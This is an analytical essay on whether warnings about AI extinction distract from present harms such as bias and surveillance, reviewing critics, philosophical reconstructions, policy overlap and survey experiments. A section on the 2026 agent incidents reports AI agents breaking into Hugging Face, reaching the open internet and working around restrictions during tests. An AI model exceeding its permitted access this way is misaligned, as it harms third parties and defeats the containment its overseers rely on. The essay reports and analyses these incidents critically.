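The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, think regulators are missing harms that AI already causes. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They accuse corporate laboratories of using bad science to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They say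 one result was the "toothless" set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023.

In May 2023, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Fast Company that Geoffrey Hinton's alarm about AI was a distraction from more pressing threats. Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, had just left Google to warn that machines might learn to destroy humanity. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* (2023) gives bias and disinformation as examples of these more pressing threats. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* highlights her further objection about whose suffering counts, in which she contrasts marginalised people whom AI is harming now with powerful people whom it might harm one day.

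More recent critics focus more on motive. In the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence turns questions about warehouse surveillance and biased software into abstract puzzles about consciousness and control, and calls this "neither accidental nor benign". He adds that such talk can make present harms seem acceptable, because they look trivial beside saving humanity. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, sees a contradiction in the industry's position. Its leaders have to say that AI will transform everything in order to raise capital, but if that is true, private companies shouldn't be in charge of it. He thinks they escape the contradiction with seven tactics, including filling the media with talk of the end of humanity so that journalists and politicians don't think about facial recognition, targeted advertising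 and copyright.

The science writer Philip Ball is mainly concerned with who gets to count as an expert. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that most predictions from people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. When Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball uses this exchange to show how far the industry has been able to set the terms of debate.

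AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, makes this argument while accepting that long-term risks are serious. Its position paper *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that superintelligence receives "outsized attention" while existing models urgently need regulation. Several academic ethicists also make the argument in a paper described in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. They blame both technology leaders and the reporters who invite their predictions.

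### Crowding out and deliberate use

Present harms could lose attention even if everybody who warns of extinction is sincere. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (July 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that a government can pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every risk, and funders have to choose. They add that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole field can end up focusing on the same problem. Richards and colleagues object to making existential risk a "global priority", as the statement of May 2023 proposed, but they don't want research on it to stop. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which could wipe out humanity but is so improbable that governments spend little on preventing it and concentrate on problems such as clean energy.

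Critics also argue that, apart from diverting attention, rules written with superintelligence in mind may interfere with other rules. For example, a government might restrict the open release of AI models to keep an uncontrollable system from spreading. That could make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and for small firms to compete with large ones.

Critics accuse AI companies of deliberately talking about extinction because it benefits them, and suggest three ways it might. First, the warnings can serve as advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a product powerful enough to end the world sounds like one worth buying. Second, the warnings can persuade governments to leave regulation to the companies, supposedly the only people who understand the danger. Third, they can shift blame from the company to the machine. Gebru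 objects to this last use in an interview with the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), whose title warns against letting companies use "runaway models" as an excuse to escape liability.

The evidence that anyone deliberately uses superintelligence as a distraction is mostly indirect. O'Sullivan cites the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested 13 billion dollars in the company, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. The board members resigned and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's concern for humanity gives way when it threatens profits. That may be so, but the episode doesn't show that anybody at OpenAI warned of extinction to distract people from bias or surveillance.

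Mulgan reports that around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington and estimates that the industry spent more than 40 million dollars on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. This is good evidence that companies want to influence the rules, but not that talk of extinction helps them do it. Mulgan also says that companies pay for university ethics centres to keep bright people away from work on enforceable rules. If he is right, a company that wants a distraction can use AI ethics just as well, which weakens the case against superintelligence arguments in particular.

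Companies can also benefit from the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's current problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of Richards's co-authors, is a vice president at Google. Their employers' interests don't make them wrong, and the same standard has to apply to executives who warn of extinction.

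The wave of publicity in September 2026 began when a junior employee resigned and accused two leading companies of recklessness, which does not fit well with a deliberate plan to advertise either company. Ball answers that the industry had spent years preparing the public to react as it did. He also thinks that the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth. If they do, their warnings are sincere, though they may still be good for business.

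### The argument in premises

Most versions of the argument appeared in magazines and interviews, and few philosophers examined it closely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out to fix this by writing it as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment in AI; (b) it leads technology executives to dominate public discussion of AI policy while they advocate self-regulation; (c) it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks; (d) it leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
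2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
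| More hype and investment | Investment has risen sharply | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily |
| Executives dominate and advocate self-regulation | They are prominent, but not alone | Their existing power explains it better | It could |
| Companies frame debate around the future | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they play down present harms |
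| Politicians legislate for the future | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

On investment, they cite a report that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach 25.2 billion dollars. They think ChatGPT both attracted the investors and made people worry more about extinction. This is plausible, but ChatGPT could have caused most of the growth and the warnings a little of it, and nobody has estimated how much. Their stronger point is that extra money for AI could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones, so a rise in investment isn't a distraction by itself. More investment can still add to present harms. O'Sullivan mentions that Elon Musk's AI company releases between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants in a largely Black part of Memphis.

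They point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the statement of May 2023 as well as executives. Tobacco and energy executives have also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing down the risks, so executives don't need to talk about extinction to be influential.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary safety standard at the White House. According to 澎湃新闻, the executives had spent the previous weeks warning that their own products might be catastrophic. The critics Bender and Hanna described much the same sequence in 2023, when voluntary promises in the summer followed warnings in May. The warnings may have made voluntary rules seem sufficient. But there might have been no rules at all without them, since most industries prefer to regulate themselves.

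There is little evidence on how companies frame the debate. Swoboda and colleagues give two examples from 2024. Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues see this as concern about a present harm. In the second example, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling the authorities about safety risks. Still, a company that apologises for a scandal may prefer to discuss the distant future with legislators, and one that silences its staff about particular dangers may talk freely about danger in general. Mulgan expects this combination, because another of his seven tactics is calling for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private.

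Swoboda and colleagues also argue that frightening people would be a risky strategy for a company, since frightened people tend to want more regulation. Mulgan would presumably reply that companies have lobbyists to block such regulation.

The two sides of the dispute about legislation interpret the same documents differently. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job loss. O'Sullivan accepts that the order mentions civil rights and labour, but says that it placed its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models. Both descriptions can be right, because an order can cover many topics and still do more about some than others. Swoboda and colleagues also cite California's governor, who signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. The veto shows that one governor was not focusing on the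 far future, but the legislature had already spent time passing the bill.

They then turn to the second premise, arguing that even if all four effects were real, present harms would lose out only if attention and resources were zero-sum, which they often are not. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about biased software might spend a limited budget on removing prejudice from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that work useless.

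### How far the reconstruction settles the matter

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". This fairly describes the evidence its defenders had offered, since most of them wrote opinion articles and did not try to measure how much attention present harms had lost. But nobody has tested the argument properly, so it may still be correct.

The reconstruction is also harder to defend than it needs to be. Its first premise lists four effects together, so a critic using it would have to establish all of them, though one would be enough. If legislators dropped a bill on hiring software to make time for one on superintelligence, superintelligence would have distracted from present harms even if investors, executives and companies had behaved no differently. The list also leaves out scholars, the group Crawford and Calo were writing about. O'Sullivan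 says that young researchers see where the money and prestige are and choose superintelligence over present harms, and none of the four effects covers this.

Much of the evidence on the other side is anecdotal, and nearly all of it dates from 2024 or earlier. Swoboda and colleagues circulated a preprint in January 2025 and published the article in *Ethics and Information Technology* that November, so they could not take account of the far larger wave of publicity in the autumn of 2026. They rely partly on data that Grunewald collected in 2023, which suggest that interest in AI ethics and funding for it held steady or grew, but both might have grown more without the attention to superintelligence.

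Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. This matters little for the reasoning, which readers can check for themselves, but it is more of a concern for the choice of examples, because a few well-chosen anecdotes can make almost any pattern look absent.

### Price's reply to *Nature*

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks that the editors of *Nature* ignored a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He calls this "big bang, low bar". He takes an example from commercial aviation, where about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year put the risk at roughly one in ten million per flight. He suggests this figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of an AI that threatens the whole species.

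The rule also affects who bears the burden of proof. Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Dismissing a real threat of extinction would be the worst error of all. Price therefore places the burden on those who want to set the threat aside, and doubts that the editors had the expertise to meet it.

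He also objects to their remarks about motives, which he compares to NASA's treatment of the engineers who advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather in January 1986. The engineers feared that the cold would damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. NASA officials scorned the warning, managers at the engineers' company overruled them, and the seals failed, killing all seven crew members. NASA's management later told the official inquiry that it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA's own engineers estimated the real risk at closer to one in 100.

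Price's reply is a good answer to anyone who says that a speculative risk deserves no attention. It is less useful for deciding how much attention the risk deserves, because his test only determines whether a danger belongs on the agenda. Asteroids pass the test too, and a fairly small programme may be the right response to them. His reply also doesn't show that talk of extinction leaves attention to present harms unaffected. If such talk does draw attention away from them, his test could at most show that the shift is justified.

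The figure is hard to use because a risk per flight has no obvious equivalent for AI, where the unit might be a year or a new model. If the acceptable risk shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit would also be far lower than one in ten million. An airliner might carry 200 people, and the world's population of 8 billion is 40 million times as many. The limit would then be one in 400 trillion, and nobody could show that any new technology is that safe.

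Price addresses this objection in the form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by threatening something so terrible that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. He accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, but thinks it irrelevant to AI because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny". If so, his argument doesn't depend much on the low bar, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction would deserve attention by any standard. But the objection applies again if the true figure is minute. Richards and colleagues think it is, and compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. The remaining disagreement is about the probability and whose estimate to trust. Price advises listening to experts, but admits that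 there are major figures on both sides.

Price also has a connection to the subject. He wrote an earlier version of his reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), with Connelly, and both held posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

### Whether the two concerns are complements

Price also asks why people shouldn't worry about both kinds of risk. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom he quotes, point out that decisions about a technology today can limit later choices, so present and future risks may need a common approach. Many people go further and say that the two concerns are complements, meaning that more attention to one increases attention to the other or makes work on it more effective.

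A little algebra shows how much this requires. Let $E$ be the attention that existential risk from AI receives, $P$ the attention that present harms receive, and $T = E + P$ the total for AI. If one more unit of $E$ raises the total by $k$ units, then

$$\frac{dP}{dE} = k - 1.$$

Let $k$ be the number of articles by which total coverage of the two concerns grows for each new article about extinction. If $k$ is 0, each new article about extinction displaces one about present harms. If $k$ is 0.5, ten new articles about extinction displace five. If $k$ is 1, present harms lose nothing, and the additional attention comes from outside AI. Only if $k$ is greater than 1 does coverage of extinction increase coverage of present harms, so a rise in the total doesn't by itself show that present harms have gained. The subjects outside AI matter too, and Richards and colleagues worry that climate change,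 nuclear war and pandemics would lose attention.

Policies that address both present harms and longer-term risks are easier to find. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for TIME, that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues, who are on the other side of the dispute, also expect work on present dangers such as manipulation by AI to reduce the longer-term ones. O'Sullivan, like many people in AI safety, wants developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it and wants international limits on the most dangerous research.

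These examples mostly show that helping with present harms would reduce future risks, whereas the distraction argument is about how talk of extinction affects action on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues think this effect is helpful, because a wider range of possible dangers strengthens the case for regulating AI now. Mulgan believes that the world has worried a great deal about AI and done very little to govern it, though he allows for exceptions, including China's increasingly detailed rules and the European Union's AI Act. The effect may also depend on the policy, since accident reporting would help with both present harms and future risks, while a ban on openly released models might not.

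### What would confirm or refute each version

If talk about extinction unintentionally crowds out attention to present harms, the effect should be visible after a sudden burst of such talk. Coxon's resignation is a useful test because it changed what people were discussing without changing how AI systems affected anyone. The pause letter is a worse test because it came shortly after the release of GPT-4, which drew attention to AI risks of every kind. Researchers could track news coverage, grants and bills on a subject such as facial recognition before and after the resignation, and compare places that paid it the most attention with places where few people heard about it. A relative decline in the places that paid the most attention would support crowding out, while the absence of one, in a study large enough to detect it, would count against it.

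Arguments about superintelligence could distract legislatures even if they don't distract the public. Hoes and Gilardi found in survey experiments that headlines about existential risk did not make people less worried about immediate harms. But a legislature has a fixed number of days in session, so it might still drop a bill on present harms to make time for superintelligence. The most direct evidence would be a committee record showing that it postponed work on a present harm for this reason.

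The claim that companies deliberately use extinction warnings to distract from present harms also requires evidence of intent. Internal messages in which executives proposed such warnings to delay rules on bias or surveillance would establish intent. A company that publicly warned of catastrophe while lobbying against binding rules to prevent it would also look insincere, though it might simply think the rules were bad. The charge would be much weaker if the same companies supported costly, enforceable rules on present harms, or if their private messages showed that executives were as frightened as they said. Even a proven plan to distract people would have failed if the warnings led to stricter laws on present harms.

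## Whether near-term and long-term questions can be separated

To measure displacement, researchers have to sort articles, grants and bills into those about superintelligence and those about present harms. People usually sort by time, calling bias and surveillance "near-term" issues and loss of control a "long-term" one. If an issue belongs in both groups, the displacement that researchers find will depend partly on where they put it. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Connected issues can still compete for money.

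### Four distinctions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers use the two labels to mark at least four different distinctions:

- Capabilities: whether the issue comes from existing AI systems or from much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society come soon or far in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the issue well or can only speculate about it.
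- Extremity: how large the effects could be.

All four are matters of degree, and writers often switch between them. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. A current problem that more advanced AI would make much worse meets both definitions.

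Four examples show how poorly the distinctions line up:

| Example | Capability needed | When the effects come | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Already in use | At once, but a lost career lasts for decades | Bias is well documented, though its size varies | Serious for each applicant, and widespread if many employers buy the same product |
| Warehouse robot | Already in use | Injuries at once, job losses over years | Injuries are well understood, job losses less so | A worker's death, or unemployment in one region |
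| Autonomous weapon | Simple versions exist, and large coordinated swarms need more | At once in battle, but an arms race could last for decades | Little public evidence of how it performs in war | From one wrongful death to a war |
| Agent that exceeds its permissions | Already exists, and could do more as it improves | At once | Companies have documented it, but nobody knows how it will change | Minor in most cases so far, loss of control at worst |

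Only the warehouse robot is clearly near-term. The hiring tool uses existing technology, but its effects could outlast the software by a generation. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect this combination because it fits neither label. They ask, for example, whether today's algorithms could make some inequalities irreversible.

The labels have also led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with survey data that he said showed experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important it was to work on the risks of such AI and whether anyone could usefully do so yet. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, expressed the second doubt by comparing worry about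 advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that people choose different problems because of how certain and how extreme those problems are. The most extreme problems tend to be the most speculative, so working on them often means giving up some certainty. People also disagree about whether they owe more to those alive today than to future generations, and whether the worst-off should come first. These disagreements would remain even if everyone stopped using the words "near-term" and "long-term".

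A newer reason to stop using the terms "near-term" and "long-term" is that forecasts have shortened. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that by 2024 many forecasts had shrunk to less than ten years. He thinks calling something "long-term" invites confusion when many leading experts say it may happen this decade. Bristow and colleagues add that "near-term" is wrong too, since bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the term can make people working on these problems sound short-sighted.

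The shorter forecasts may be wrong, but "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels for the two groups if their accuracy depends on a forecast the groups dispute. Shorter forecasts also weaken the idea that one group cares about living people and the other about their distant descendants, because someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years is worried about people already alive.

### Existential risk that accumulates

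Present harms might also contribute to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the familiar scenario in which a superintelligence abruptly causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some further event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

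Her illustration, the "perfect storm MISTER" (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement), is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake recordings have made public debate almost impossible, and governments of every kind watch their citizens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and disinformation during the blackout leads to riots. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, although no single AI system has taken over the world.

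Kasirzadeh leaves mathematical models to future work, but some simple arithmetic shows what the hypothesis requires. Suppose a society can at first absorb a shock of size $R_0$. Each year AI reduces this capacity by $d$, and repairs restore $r$. After $n$ years the society can absorb a shock of size

$$R_n = R_0 - n(d-r).$$

If $R_0$ is 100, $d$ is 5 and $r$ is 2, the society could survive a shock of 50 after 16 years but not after 17. If repairs kept pace with the damage, it could survive that shock at any time. The hypothesis therefore depends on AI weakening institutions faster than people repair them, and nobody has measured either rate.

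One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of many civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered from the worst of it. She also considers the objection that nobody could predict such complicated interactions. She answers that regulators should monitor them for warning signs, though she accepts that the necessary systems need a great deal of development.

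If she is right, a grant to combat disinformation is also a grant to reduce existential risk, and it makes little sense to count it as only one of the two. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) describe a similar path, in which human rights violations erode democracy and weak democracies then fail to coordinate against existential threats. They think longtermists neglect this path because it is harder to model, but say that it would take empirical research to establish such a bias.

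The accumulative hypothesis doesn't make every present harm existential, as Kasirzadeh says, and her scenario uses only harms that could affect whole societies. A hiring program that unfairly rejects a few hundred people wrongs each of them but doesn't bring civilisation closer to collapse. Anyone who ranked present harms by their contribution to a collapse would probably put this one near the bottom, and people in AI ethics complain that such harms are given low priority.

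### Agreeing on policies for different reasons

Companies routinely plan for both likely small losses and unlikely large ones. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) give the example of a chemicals firm where one executive worries about spills and another about whether the business will survive; a competent management team would prepare for both. Sætra and Danaher suggest placing AI risks on a grid by likelihood and impact, then deciding in each case whether to tolerate the risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity. They tentatively rate discrimination as extremely likely but lower in overall impact, and runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact.

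People using the grid would have to state what they disagree about, but they would still have to decide how to divide a budget, and they would argue over where to place runaway AI. The firm's executives also work for the same owners, whereas people who disagree about AI may disagree about whose losses matter most.

Sætra and Danaher separate the assessment of a risk from the politics of discussing it. Some critics object mainly to the politics. Bender has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Gebru has linked their ideas to eugenics. Such critics think that even filling in the grid together concedes too much. Sætra and Danaher doubt that these critics would accept their method, but see a slim chance of cooperation on a few policies.

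*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes cooperation between people focused on near-term and long-term questions through an "incompletely theorized agreement". In such an agreement, a term from constitutional law, people support the same policy for different reasons and leave their deeper disagreement unresolved. Stix and Maas give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. The method suits urgent problems and disagreements that are unlikely to be settled soon.

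Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggest four areas where people with near-term and long-term concerns about AI could cooperate: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, international rules on military AI, protection against disinformation, and limits on technology that lets authorities shape what citizens think. Two people might support the same rule limiting the release of a powerful model, one because criminals would use it against vulnerable people and the other because later versions might be uncontrollable. On military AI, activists and lawyers from both groups had already worked together for years.

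Stix and Maas acknowledge that the agreement may break down when technology changes, since nobody has worked out its limits. It may also stop a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy. The worst outcome is an agreement so vague that it commits nobody to anything, such as a principle that developers should ensure responsible AI. They therefore advise sticking to concrete measures, such as a certificate that requires specified tests.

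More recent work suggests that the two fields share enough problems to work on together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, although the great majority of the 3,555 papers they examined do not engage with the other field. They recommend joint work on particular problems, without trying to merge the communities or their philosophies.

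### The agent incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are the hardest to classify as either near-term or long-term concerns. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they harmed a real company while trying to do well on a test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude had reached the open internet (Fortune, 2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Claude had worked around restrictions in some cases, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the behaviour minimal.

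These were all present harms, but for years people in AI safety had to warn of such behaviour mainly through thought experiments about paperclips. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) rejects the idea that AI "went rogue", but grants that the safety community can plausibly claim vindication.

The evidence only partly matches the theory. In September Anthropic called Claude's behaviour in the earlier incidents misaligned, but said the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given and never tried to conceal evidence. In some cases they tried to stop the task. Anthropic has an interest in how its own product is judged, but its account describes something much closer to a reckless employee than to a machine with plans of its own, which is the subject of the theory's more frightening claims.

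The incidents also show how much a measurement of displacement can depend on how articles are sorted. Suppose a newspaper printed 40 articles a month on present harms before a break-in, and 30 a month afterwards, plus 20 on the break-in itself. Coverage of present harms rose from 40 to 50 if the 20 are included, but fell from 40 to 30 if they count as coverage of superintelligence. Many such articles would belong in both groups. Klonick notes that Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against existential risk from AI, responded to the Hugging Face break-in by renewing calls for an international ban on superintelligence.

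### Whether ordinary law is enough

One reply is that dealing with a break-in doesn't require a theory of superintelligence. Klonick, like Newport, blames OpenAI's poor containment. She recommends mandatory incident reports, independent audits, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal testing. She argues that people need only believe that AI companies are ordinary firms that cut corners to support these measures.

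Existing law already addresses part of this problem. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, victims would most likely sue for negligence, and would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. They may not need to explain what happened inside the model. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Axios also reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in, a sign that they may investigate it under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws.

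But the rules have gaps. The main American computer-crime statute requires intent, and no person at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the statute would probably have prohibited the same actions by a human, but considers it uncertain how the law applies when the immediate actor is an AI system. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, existing frameworks were not built for such questions. Three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but LawAI, a legal research institute, finds it far from clear that the break-in triggered any of these duties. Klonick adds that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover systems that a company uses internally.

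So existing law looks insufficient, but it seems that ordinary kinds of law could be enough for incidents like these. Legislators could close all of these gaps without forming a view on superintelligence.

Superintelligence arguments may still affect how liability law works. Negligence depends on what a company should have foreseen, and a decade of published warnings about agents that exceed their instructions could help a plaintiff show that OpenAI should have foreseen such behavior. Courts also expect more precautions when the foreseeable harm is worse. Spending a few million dollars on containment might be reasonable if the worst outcome is a stolen database, but it would be far too little if the worst outcome is loss of control. Liability is also of limited use against the largest catastrophes, because nobody could sue after human extinction, and even after a smaller catastrophe a company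 can't pay damages greater than its assets.

### Where priorities still conflict

Some near-term and long-term concerns conflict less than they seem to. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed a bill that would make large AI companies report safety incidents and build the means to shut their systems down. Klonick fears that a "kill switch" addresses an imaginary problem of overpowerful machines and ignores corporate negligence. But incident reporting is also on her own list of measures, and factory robots have had emergency stop buttons for decades for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Her stronger point is that legislators find it hard to replace a regulatory system once they have chosen it, so a poor first choice could last for years.

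Agreement on incident reporting can also break down over details. A law limited to catastrophic incidents would not cover the biased hiring tool, but if it covered every unfair decision, serious warnings might be lost among thousands of minor reports. People also want reports for different purposes. Anthropic withheld some details of its October cases, including the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems. People worried mainly about security might approve, but those more concerned with accountability would want the people affected to know.

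Kasirzadeh also proposes different institutions for the two kinds of risk. For decisive risk, she proposes central, international control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do. She supports having both, but a government with a limited number of qualified inspectors would have to decide how many to send to the largest laboratories and how many to hospitals, banks and employers.

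Loi and colleagues think the deepest conflict comes from counting future generations in expected-value reasoning, because almost no present harm can outweigh the total. They conclude that the two perspectives are "structurally at odds" because one framework is "designed to override the other". This fairly describes the strictest form of longtermism, but not the views of everyone who fears superintelligence, since many fear for people alive today. The rights-based approach that Loi and colleagues prefer can also override expected-value reasoning, because under it benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights.

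Bristow and colleagues describe a similar difference in values. People in AI safety tend to seek the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations, while people in AI ethics give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, observes that demands for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, and that people in AI safety rarely object to work on bias. Loi and colleagues would probably answer that longtermists already receive outsized resources and so have less reason to complain.

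A foundation that can pay for only one researcher may still have to choose between somebody who tests hiring software for discrimination and somebody who studies how to control agents more capable than people. Work on either problem would mostly not help with the other, although some projects, such as better methods for finding out why a model made a decision, would serve both purposes. The choice depends on how likely the foundation thinks a catastrophe is, how much one researcher could do about it, and how much weight it gives to people being turned down for jobs today.

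## Survey experiments and opinion polls on public concern

Public concern is the easiest to test of the five places where talk of superintelligence might draw attention away from present harms, because researchers can randomly assign people to read about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The data support a slightly narrower conclusion than the one in the title, that reading a few headlines about extinction does not reliably make people take present harms less seriously.

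### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in research. Study 1 took place on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups.

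Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. Study 1 measured what Hoes and Gilardi call capability, by asking how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. They later thought this question mixed up two things, so Study 2 asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three measures.

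They preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, recording their predictions before collecting the data. With that many tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four results would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The P values in the table are corrected for this. Each gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The changes in the table are differences between people who read about extinction and the control group.

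| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
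| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause it, without weakening their belief that AI could cause present harms. In Study 1, belief in present harms also grew, by about two-thirds as much, as people who consider the two concerns complementary would predict. In Study 3, the increase in that belief was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

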